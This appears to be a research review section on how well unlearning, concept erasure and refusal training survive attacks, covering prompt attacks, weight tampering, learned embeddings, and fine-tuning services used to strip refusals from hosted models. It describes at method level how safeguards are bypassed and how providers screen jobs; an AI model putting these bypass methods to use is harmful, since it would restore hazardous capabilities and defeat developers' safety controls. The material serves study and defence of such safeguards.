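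The Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* puts the case for unlearning more strongly than the paper does. It describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether" and reports that jailbreaks fail afterwards. The paper notes that an earlier version of the method did not stop people from retraining an open model to regain the knowledge, and it recommends unlearning mainly to companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could give ordinary users the unlearned model and let approved virologists and security researchers use the original.

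### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight points during training. They added one model published by another team, for a total of 65. They then tested all 65 with the same 11 attacks they used on refusal training and measured how far the biology score rose.

The original model scored 70%. For each method, the table gives results for the version that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last two columns apply the recovered share to these scores:

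$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{unlearned}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

| Method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by input | Recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
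| RMU with simulated attacks on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 18% | 84% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% | 85% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 4% | 93% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

Unlearning with representation rerouting lowered the model's score by 44 points. The best input attack recovered 2 of them, or about 5%, and the best tampering attack recovered 40, or about 91%. Because the published scores have only two decimal places, the 5% could be anything from about 2% to 7%, which is still far below 91%.

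TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, is the only method in the table that held up well against tampering. However, the resulting model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Gradient difference, which trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text, left it similarly impaired.

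Fine-tuning on biology papers probably raised the score by recovering knowledge the model already had, rather than by teaching it new biology. The same tampering attacks raised the original model's score by only one point, so they contained little that it didn't already know. A single training step on non-hazardous biology also raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step could hardly have taught the model so much about hazardous biology, which the training text left out.

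Che and colleagues also compared the attacks across all 65 models. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then tried another input attack, which it kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this private attack on 60 models, four fewer than for the five published attacks.

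As in the refusal experiment, someone with only a chat window could have run just PAIR and the handwritten prompt. They would therefore have recovered at most what the table shows for input attacks. Che and colleagues also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but dropped both methods because they consistently failed.

### Attacks with and without gradients

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested gradient attacks and query-only attacks separately. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then ran an improved version of GCG, which uses gradients, and two query-only attacks, Crescendo and DIA (dialogue injection attack). Crescendo works through a conversation of several turns, and DIA plants invented dialogue in the prompt. Both use other language models to write and judge the attempts.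 Before unlearning, Llama scored 69.1% and Zephyr 65.9% on the biology questions.

| Model | Method | After unlearning | GCG (gradients) | DIA (queries) | Crescendo (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
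| Llama-3-8B | OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

The gap between GCG and the two query-only attacks was widest for OrthoGrad on Llama, where GCG recovered 84% of the lost accuracy and the query-only attacks recovered none. OrthoGrad trains the model to get worse on hazardous text, but first removes any part of each weight change that would affect its performance on other text. GCG doesn't alter the weights, so an attacker who has them could recover most of this model's lost knowledge without retraining it.

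Diamant and colleagues conclude from results like this that unlearned models are "relatively safe without full access". They note exceptions, the largest being ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo reached 54.1%, higher than GCG, and recovered about 70% of what the model had lost.

On the same model, the testers tried an even simpler approach, putting a few answered questions from ordinary high-school and college biology ahead of each hazardous one. This harmless text, which anyone could type, raised the score to 55.8%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. On Llama, the same approach raised ELM's score by only six points, and it had no effect on the other methods on either model. The correct answers may make the text look like an expert's, which is the context ELM teaches the model to avoid. In Che and colleagues' experiment, input attacks also weakened ELM more than any other method, so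 its weakness is probably real.

The query-only failures are less convincing than they look. In seven of the ten rows, the model scored lower under both attacks than it did on plain questions, which an attacker can always ask. Five of the 20 query-only scores are also 24.7%, across different methods and attacks. A model that answered every question with the same letter would produce this pattern. If this happened, the attacks stopped the model from responding to what the questions asked, and we can learn little from their failure about what a better prompt could extract.

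Designing a fair prompt attack is also harder for knowledge than for refusals, because the prompt can supply the knowledge being tested. Diamant and colleagues tried PAIR but had to drop it because its helper model kept including the answer or a strong hint in the prompt, so a correct reply no longer showed that the target model knew the answer.

RMU resisted every attack in this study, but it lowered Llama's MMLU score from 60% to 40% and its score on 100 safe questions about closely related biology from 100% to 26%, about the level of guessing. On Zephyr, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only one point, but the score on the safe questions still fell from 98% to 47%. GPT-5.2 wrote these questions, and no human biologist checked them, but Li and colleagues had already found that RMU removed knowledge of introductory virology as well as dangerous virology. A company that offered everyone only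 such a model would serve legitimate biologists poorly, so it would have good reason to keep a version with more biology knowledge for approved users.

### Rewording the question

Other researchers had already recovered unlearned answers just by changing the wording of the prompts. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) rephrased the WMDP questions, translated them, or preceded them with unrelated questions and answers. They tested RMU and LLMU, an older method that trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. The best of these changes raised the biology score from 14.6% to 29.3% for RMU on Zephyr, and from 3.0% to 37.4% for LLMU on Llama.

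The starting scores are well below chance because the models could fail to answer in this version of the test. The paper also reports accuracy on answered questions alone, and dividing overall accuracy by that figure gives the share of questions answered. Zephyr with RMU answered about 37% of the original questions and got 39% of those right. After the questions were translated into Hindi, it answered about 91% and got 32% of those right. It answered more often but no more accurately, so most of the apparent recovery was guesswork.

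With LLMU, by contrast, translation did bring back real knowledge. The Llama version answered only about 5% of the original questions but 77% of the Hindi ones, and it got 49% of those right, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. The recovered-share formula gives a gain of 51%, but it counts the increase in questions answered as recovered knowledge. Measured from the 25% that guessing would give, the recovery is about 27%.

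Doshi and Stickland's test may also explain why translation worked for them but not for Che and colleagues. If a test takes the most likely letter as the answer, the model can't leave a question unanswered, so an attack can't raise the score just by getting it to answer.

Access to the weights made a much bigger difference here too. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models on general web text, which took about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip. All four models' biology scores returned to within two points of their original levels or slightly above them.

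### Deleting single facts

Earlier work on deleting individual facts found a much smaller gap between attackers with the weights and those without. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used model editing, which finds the layer where a fact seems to be stored and changes the weights there. The study deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, an open model, using only facts with single-word answers that the model was known to get right. An attack succeeded if any of the attacker's 20 guesses was correct.

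The weight-access attacks read the model's activations. A language model builds up its prediction layer by layer, and one can convert the activations at any layer into a list of likely next words. After an edit, the deleted answer often appeared among the likely words in the middle layers and then disappeared before the end. Attackers who collected guesses from those layers recovered 38% of the deleted facts. The query-only attack, which used another model to rephrase the question many times and then sampled answers, recovered 29%.

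Patil and colleagues extended the editing so that it also made the middle layers as uncertain as possible about the next word. Rephrasing then became the stronger attack, recovering 28% of the facts, while attacks on activations recovered only about 2%. Since people with the weights can rephrase questions too, access to the weights gave attackers no advantage against this defence, at least with the attacks they tried.

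The gap also varied widely with the editing method and the facts. With another method and a second set of questions, reading the activations recovered 89% of the facts and rephrasing recovered 29%. More importantly, Patil and colleagues never fine-tuned the edited models. In the WMDP experiments, fine-tuning usually gave weight holders most of their advantage, so the 38% probably understates what they could have recovered. Rephrasing may also work only against this kind of deletion, because an edit targets one wording of one fact and can miss other wordings, while RMU and similar methods train on a large body of text about the whole subject. With 20 guesses, an attacker might also sometimes find a common answer by luck.

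### How much an interface protects

Most of this evidence suggests that keeping weights private has a real benefit. On seven of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested, tampering recovered at least 70% of the lost biology, and no input attack recovered more than 30%. On refusal training, a strong multi-turn attack had done about as well as tampering. The difference makes sense because a prompt only has to change whether the model answers to defeat refusal training, but it has to restore activations that the training scrambled to defeat RMU.

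There is weaker evidence that an unlearned model is safe behind an interface, because one attack's failure is poor evidence that every attack would fail. Diamant and colleagues tried two query-only attacks, and Che and colleagues tried two that an ordinary user could run. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks against refusal training. Nobody has put as much effort into attacking unlearned models with prompts, and the AI Security Institute's private attack shows that a new attack can outperform the published ones.

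The models are also small, nearly all with seven or eight billion weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still runs its WMDP tests on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. A larger model could be easier or harder to attack. It may keep better track of a long conversation, which would help an attack like Crescendo. It also has more knowledge to remove and more ways to work out a missing fact from those that remain.

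Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of how much practical help a model would give. Che and colleagues compared models' WMDP biology scores with their results on a separate, private test of dual-use biology from the AI Security Institute. The correlation was 0.64, so one test accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The increase in a model's WMDP score after tampering also did not predict its performance on the private test well.

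One experiment with free-form answers found less benefit from unlearning. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) attacked Llama-2-7B before and after eight kinds of unlearning, and used a language model to judge whether its answers on hazardous biology were harmful. A multi-turn attack succeeded 24% of the time on the original model and between 19% and 40% of the time on the unlearned ones. An automated prompt search succeeded less often after seven of the eight kinds, and never succeeded after two of them. The judge looked for harmful content, but a model with no real knowledge can still write something that sounds dangerous and is wrong. The multi-turn result therefore shows that unlearned models will still discuss the subject, but doesn't establish that they know it.

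A company that hosts an unlearned model can test it by tampering with its own copy before outsiders find a working prompt. In Che and colleagues' experiment, models that regained more biology knowledge after pruning or fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks. Adding tampering results to input-attack results improved predictions of a model's worst case, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. If a few training steps on harmless text bring the knowledge back, it was still in the weights, and the company is relying on nobody finding the right prompt. The company would also have to be careful about selling fine-tuning, since customers could use it to run the same training steps.

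## Erased concepts in image generators

Prompts recovered little of the biology knowledge unlearned from small language models, but they work much better against image generators. An attacker who can keep trying prompts and see the results can bring back an erased subject almost every time with ordinary sentences. Image generators can also take inputs other than words, and these often recover a concept that the generator no longer produces when prompted with its name. What an attacker can recover therefore depends on which inputs the interface accepts as well as on who holds the weights.

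### From a prompt to a picture

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. It is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time:

1. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, an embedding, for each one. It then combines these into embeddings that represent the whole prompt.
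2. The program fills a small grid with random noise.
3. A second network, the denoiser, takes the grid and the prompt's embeddings and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The program subtracts some of that noise and repeats the step, often 50 times.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid into a full-size picture.

The denoiser learns from captioned pictures. The trainer adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a picture, which gives a noisy version $x_t$ at noise level $t$, and minimises the error in the denoiser's guess:

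$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the embedded caption and $\theta$ is the model's weights. When the model generates an image, the denoiser makes one prediction $p$ with the prompt and another prediction $u$ without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between $p$ and $u$ so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

Erased stable diffusion (ESD), a widely tested erasure method, reverses this. For a prompt that names the unwanted concept, it trains the denoiser to predict

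$$u - \eta\,(p - u),$$

where $p$ and $u$ are the original model's predictions and $\eta$ sets the strength. Naming the concept then steers the picture away from it. Unified concept editing (UCE) needs no training. It uses a formula to calculate new weights for the layers through which the prompt influences the denoiser. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, timed both methods on erasing parachutes. UCE took 1.4 seconds and ESD about three and a half hours.

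AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder. Safe latent diffusion adjusts the denoiser's predictions during image generation without changing any weights, so people running their own copy of the model can leave it out.

### Embeddings in place of words

A program that runs the model can skip the lookup in the first step and insert an embedding that belongs to no word. People use this to personalise a generator. In a technique called textual inversion, they take a few pictures of a subject, hold the weights fixed, and search for the embedding $e$ that makes the denoiser's error on those pictures as small as possible:

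$$e^* = \arg\min_e \; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e, t)\|^2$$

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attacked seven erasure methods by replacing the erased concept's name in the prompt with a learned embedding. They assumed an attacker who had the erased model's weights but could not change them. Averaged over the methods, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures when the prompt named it and in 57.9% when the prompt used the embedding. The rate for the unerased model was 77.9%. For the faces of two film stars, the attack raised the rate from 8.2% to 67.1%. It did not always work, as models erased with Forget-Me-Not still produced no recognisable churches or English springer spaniels.

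An embedding might add a new concept instead of recovering one that remained in the model. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. This makes recovery the more likely explanation for most of the results, though digits are far simpler than faces.

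To carry out this attack, the attacker needs the weights, or a good substitute for them, to compute the embedding, and an interface that accepts embeddings to use it. A service with only a text box provides neither.

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which minimises the same error but searches only for real tokens and puts them in front of the original prompt. The search still uses the erased model's gradients, but anyone can type the resulting prompt without a special interface. Against ESD, it raised the rate for churches from 14% to 60% and for parachutes from 4% to 54%. Finding each prompt took 26 to 39 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the type of concept.

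An attacker can also prepare prompts without using the erased model. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, Ring-A-Bell, that uses only a text encoder. It subtracts the embeddings of harmless prompts from those of matching prompts that contain the concept, much as Arditi and colleagues did with activations to find the refusal direction. It then searches for tokens that shift a prompt in the resulting direction. Hsu and colleagues report that this raised the success rate by more than 30% against most of the erasure methods they tried. They also tested such prompts on four hosted services, including Midjourney and DALL·E 2, and concluded that the prompts could evade existing safeguards.

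These early studies used different models and concepts, so their success rates do not show how much an embedding interface adds. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison because it tests textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk on the same seven erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten objects and three art styles. Both attacks use the weights, and they differ mainly in whether the attacker can submit embeddings or only words. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. Higher is better in the last column, which covers subjects that the erasure should have left alone.

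| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Words found with gradients | Learned embedding | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, prompt layers only | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, whole denoiser | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
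| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

For the first three methods, embeddings recovered the concept 44 to 51 percentage points more often than typed prompts did. With RECE, typed prompts rarely recovered the concept, but embeddings did so more than half the time.

AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) points out that this leaves the original denoiser in place, so an embedding that produces the concept must exist. Finding that embedding was not always easier than attacking other methods, but a person with the weights doesn't need to search for it, because they can put the original text encoder back. *TEA* (2026), a newer defence that also retrains only the text encoder, has the same weakness. It held the average success rate of several prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 7.5%, compared with about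 25% for two rival defences. This helps protect a service that accepts only text, but an interface that takes finished embeddings would bypass the retrained encoder.

### The same erased models at several levels of access

A provider might keep the weights private but let customers supply their own embeddings. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday subjects, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using three methods. The third, Receler, trains against attack prompts. They computed some inputs on the erased model and others on the original, which stood in for a model the attacker could not reach. A detector found the subject in 96.1% of the original model's pictures.

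| Input | Computed on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | A text encoder | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding | Erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise, empty prompt | Original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise, empty prompt | Erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

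For attacks using embeddings, having the erased model's weights raised the rate by 44 to 55 percentage points. Slightly altering the example pictures before computing embeddings on the original model closed part of that gap, raising the rate to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. Weng and colleagues call the attacks computed on the original model black-box, but "partial access" describes them better, because a plain text box would not accept an embedding or a custom grid of noise. The attacker also needs a model closely related to the hosted one, which a company that never released the original would not have supplied.

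The starting-noise results should be read differently because the attacker already has a picture of the erased concept. The attacker takes a picture of an airplane, for example, runs the drawing process backwards to find noise that would lead to it, and then runs the process forwards from that noise. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the noise preserves information about the picture. The method still matters for services that edit uploaded pictures. *REFORGE* (2026) describes an attack through such an interface, in which the attacker uses a public model to prepare an image and submits it along with the text.

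Li and colleagues compared five attacks on nine erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six concepts and 80 prompts for each. The two attacks that used the weights and also controlled an image or the starting noise succeeded about 71% and 70% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, which used the weights for gradient-based prompt searches, succeeded 52% and 7% of the time. Ring-A-Bell, the only query-only attack, succeeded 11% of the time. The three most successful attacks all used the weights, which suggests that keeping them private helps, but P4D also used them and did worse than Ring-A-Bell, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the access. The scoring was also lenient, since the nudity detector counted exposed feet and armpits, and a picture counted as Van Gogh's style if that was among a classifier's top ten predictions.

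A stronger query-only attack reverses the ranking, outperforming an attack that uses the weights. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model write natural-sounding prompts, scored the resulting pictures and used the scores to guide the next batch of prompts, with a limit of 100 pictures per starting prompt. Across five erasure methods, the search produced nudity for 97.8% of 200 starting prompts, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the weights. The search needed 32 pictures on average, counting each failure as 100. Against one method, MACE, the rates were 12% for plain prompts, 22% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 97% for the new search.

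Some of that success comes from the number of attempts. If each of 32 attempts had an independent 12% chance, at least one would work about 98% of the time. The 97.8% also isn't the share of the original model's ability that was recovered, because the unerased model produced nudity for only half the starting prompts when it drew one picture for each. When Koma and colleagues also required a good-quality picture that matched the description, their average fell to about 53% and UnlearnDiffAtk's to 19%, although their search had been optimized for quality and matching too. A smaller test with golf balls is harder to explain by repetition. A model that had golf balls erased with Receler drew none for 50 plain prompts, but the search got one for 92% of them.

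This suggests that keeping the weights private does little to prevent the recovery of erased concepts from an image generator if the service places no other limits on its users, though it does not mean that outsiders do better than an attacker with the weights.

Most of the evidence comes from one old model. *GEM* (2026) left out several popular erasure methods because they or their existing code did not work on the newer FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. Some methods that do run on newer models barely erase anything, leaving an attack little to recover. The original Stable Diffusion 3 already failed to draw the requested concept in 31% of pictures, and three of the 11 existing methods that Li and colleagues tried raised this only to between 34% and 35%.

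### Whether the concept is gone

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the training redirects prompts that name it. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input.

Part of the evidence that erased models avoid a concept they still contain comes from embeddings. Pham and colleagues found that an embedding learned on an erased model also produced the erased concept in the original Stable Diffusion. They concluded that erasure had left the concept intact and only changed which inputs produce it, which makes erasure a form of input filtering. *TINA+* (2026) recovered concepts with no text input, across several methods and model designs. Erased concepts may also reappear without an attacker. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that a prompt that looks safe in one test can reproduce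 the erased concept when the model starts from different, ordinary random noise.

One objection to some of this work is that the attacker's example picture may itself supply the erased concept. Li and colleagues tested this with an attack that adjusts the starting noise. Against ESD, the attack succeeded 95% of the time when it started from noise derived from a picture and 61% of the time when it started from random noise, so the picture helped, but much of the concept came from the model.

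In Lu and colleagues' tests, the best evidence for removal came from gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the concept. Textual inversion then had a success rate of only 0.6%. The researchers also ran the first 10 of 50 generation steps with the original model and the rest with the erased model. A classifier recognised the concept in 62.1% of the resulting images for UCE but only 3.2% for gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent also damaged the rest of the model, which produced recognisable images of unrelated subjects 52.2% of the time, against 75.0% for UCE. Even after gradient ascent, adding extra noise during generation occasionally brought the concept back where the optimised attacks had failed.

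*Unlearn in Context* (2026) suggests removing a concept less destructively by erasing it across many varied descriptions instead of one keyword. Its explanation of why this should remove the concept is still a hypothesis. Resistance to attack does not establish removal either. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a 0% success rate for the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, but its method checks each prompt's embedding for the erased concept before the model generates an image, which very effectively blocks prompts from reaching the concept.

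Another test is to fine-tune a model after a concept has been erased. Li and colleagues trained small add-on modules on Van Gogh images for 100 steps. Their own erasure method kept the style out of 99% of pictures before this training and out of none afterwards, while AdvUnlearn still kept it out of 72.5%. The modules may have learned some of the style afresh from the training images. Li and colleagues also cite 2025 work by George and colleagues in which erased concepts reappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated data, which is stronger evidence that the ability to produce them had survived erasure. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) restored erased concepts by changing the weights of both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, so this weakness is not limited to the older design.

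The dispute is partly about what it could mean to remove a visual concept. A model that draws people, skin and clothing well has most of what it needs to draw nudity, and an attacker may be able to combine those abilities to produce it. Complete removal might then require removing the model's ability to draw many things that people want, which is consistent with the damage that gradient ascent caused. The evidence suggests that ESD and UCE make the model avoid a concept rather than remove it. The more aggressive methods come closer to removal, but they would reduce the quality of the model's other images.

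### What a hosted service adds

A company that hosts an image generator can check prompts, check pictures before releasing them, and limit or close accounts. It can also refuse embeddings, uploaded pictures and custom starting noise. Koma and colleagues turned the safety filters off and assumed that the attacker could generate all 100 allowed pictures and see each one. They excluded services that allow far fewer attempts, delay results or withhold pictures. Their 97.8% result therefore applies to a model that attackers can reach only through text prompts, but without safety filters or these tighter limits.

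Simple prompt filters stop only some attacks. In Koma and colleagues' test, a gibberish detector flagged every Ring-A-Bell prompt but only 26% of their own prompts. It also flagged 51% of the original test prompts, so a provider could not make it much stricter without rejecting ordinary requests. The embedding check in *Semantic Surgery* might do better, and a service could use it to log repeated attack attempts, even failed ones.

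An output filter checks the picture, so it can catch an erased concept whichever input brought it back. It also hides the pictures that a search like Koma and colleagues' learns from. But a filter can fail to recognize the concept. Hsu and colleagues describe earlier work in which explicit pictures got past Stable Diffusion's own filter when the prompt contained a lot of extra wording. Artistic style is even harder to judge. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD 32% of the time if the style had to be the classifier's top prediction, and 76% if it could be any of the top three. A filter that blocked a picture only when Van Gogh was the top prediction would let many of those pictures through, while one that used the top three would block more innocent work.

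Account limits work best together with the filters. A cap of 30 pictures would interrupt many of the searches, but it would also annoy people who make dozens of drafts. If a provider instead counts blocked pictures, it can cut off an attacker much sooner without affecting most customers.

None of these controls restricts someone who downloads the model, and that person can also insert embeddings. Pham and colleagues cite a 2022 online tutorial on removing a safety filter in five seconds. Like refusal training, erasure stays in the downloaded weights and may still stop a casual user. But anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so nobody needs to attack an erased copy to generate the missing concepts. Erasure can hinder a determined user only if the developer never publishes the original model.

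## Fine-tuning services that change weights the customer never sees

Some companies that host language models let customers retrain them by submitting training examples, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2025, researchers used such services to remove most of the refusal training from models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for an average of about $50 a job. Keeping the weights secret did little to protect refusal training from anyone who could pay to retrain the models, although the companies still had other ways to limit the damage.

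### Training by upload

Businesses buy fine-tuning to make a model write in a particular format, keep to a house style or sort documents the way they want. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says a customer must upload at least ten prompts, each with the reply the model should give, and suggests starting with 50.

The provider computes the gradients and changes the weights, as someone with the weights would on their own machine. But the customer chooses the training examples, which largely determine the direction of the change.

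A provider doesn't have to change every weight. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation in its service, a method that trains a small add-on for the model. Suppose one layer's weights form a grid $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves $W$ alone, trains two thin grids $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. Training fewer numbers is cheaper, but it doesn't offer much protection against misuse, because small changes to the weights can undo refusal training.

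Customers still can't read the model's activations or delete chosen weights. But in Che and colleagues' tests on open models, fine-tuning alone undid most refusal training and most unlearning.

### From ten examples to screened uploads

In an early study of this problem in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites the study's main result, that ten well-chosen examples could make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. OpenAI's guide requires at least ten examples in a fine-tuning file.

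Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a policy brief on the study that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model than to one that customers can only query. Qi's team also found that ordinary fine-tuning, with no bad intent, could weaken a model's refusals. A provider therefore can't assume that a customer whose model has become less safe intended this.

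Providers now check fine-tuning jobs at several points. OpenAI rejects a training file if too many of its examples break the company's rules. Microsoft screens the file when the customer imports it, and after training it simulates conversations with the model to measure how often they produce harmful content. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, such as self-harm instructions and advice on committing crimes, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. It tells the customer which categories the model failed, which helps honest customers fix their data but could also help an attacker adjust a second attempt. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) adds that the company monitored how customers used their fine-tuned models and kept running automated safety tests on them.

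Tests of finished models can also go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The model failed the safety tests, although an earlier run with the same file and settings had passed. A reply said OpenAI had updated its system to prevent this.

The checks stopped the early attacks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the methods published in 2023 no longer worked on the services tested, but that the paper's own attacks succeeded.

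### FAR.AI's tests on three companies' models

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published early results in February 2025 in *Illusory Safety*. Murphy and most of the team worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. They also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1. They trained each model to give in to a particular jailbreak prompt, using files that got past any screening the provider had.

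The researchers tested the models with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in six categories. A language model scores the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 100%, based on whether it is a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request, and the highest score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%, including three with secret weights and one that anyone could download. The training files differed between models, so this comparison can't show whether secrecy had a small benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely.

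The full study, published in July, added newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best type of attack scored close to the maximum on nearly all of them. A job on a closed model took between an hour and a half and four hours on average. Removing GPT-4.1's refusals took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a person's time. In several cases the more recent models were easier to attack.

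Fine-tuning attacks also worked better than jailbreak prompts. Murphy and colleagues tried three kinds of strong jailbreak prompt on models they had not fine-tuned. All three scored below 60% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 50% on the other models, while the best type of fine-tuning attack scored 80% or more. Three kinds of prompt are a small sample of what attackers could try, so the true gap may be narrower.

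The retrained models mostly kept their general abilities. On 570 questions from the academic exam MMLU, three of four OpenAI models scored about as well after the attack as before, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse. That makes retraining more useful to an attacker than a convoluted prompt that degrades the answers. But StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and every test was a single question and answer. The scores are therefore evidence that the models had stopped refusing, but much weaker evidence of how far the answers would help someone commit a crime.

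Screening seems to have reduced the damage in some cases. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which offered Claude 3 Haiku, screened training files, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers could therefore train Gemini models both on openly harmful files and on files built to pass other companies' screening. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the openly harmful files raised the harmfulness score by about 50 percentage points more than the files built to pass screening, but on Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points. Amazon's screening also blocked some of the team's files. A provider that screens files can force attackers to use weaker ones, though on Gemini 2.0 Flash the weaker files still accounted for most of the increase in harmfulness.

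In the February report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, but the companies had apparently not used one. Such a filter runs outside the weights, so retraining would not have affected it. The high scores therefore reflect missing filters as well as the weakness of refusal training. The team added that more sophisticated attacks could get past a filter too.

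### Why checking one sample at a time falls short

A training file can do damage without containing anything harmful. Che and colleagues restored much of the biology knowledge that had been unlearned from open models by training them on harmless biology, and a provider that inspected such a file would find no reason to reject it. The provider might still catch the harmful answers when the customer later asked for them. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking both the training data and the answers is not enough if each check looks at only one sample at a time.

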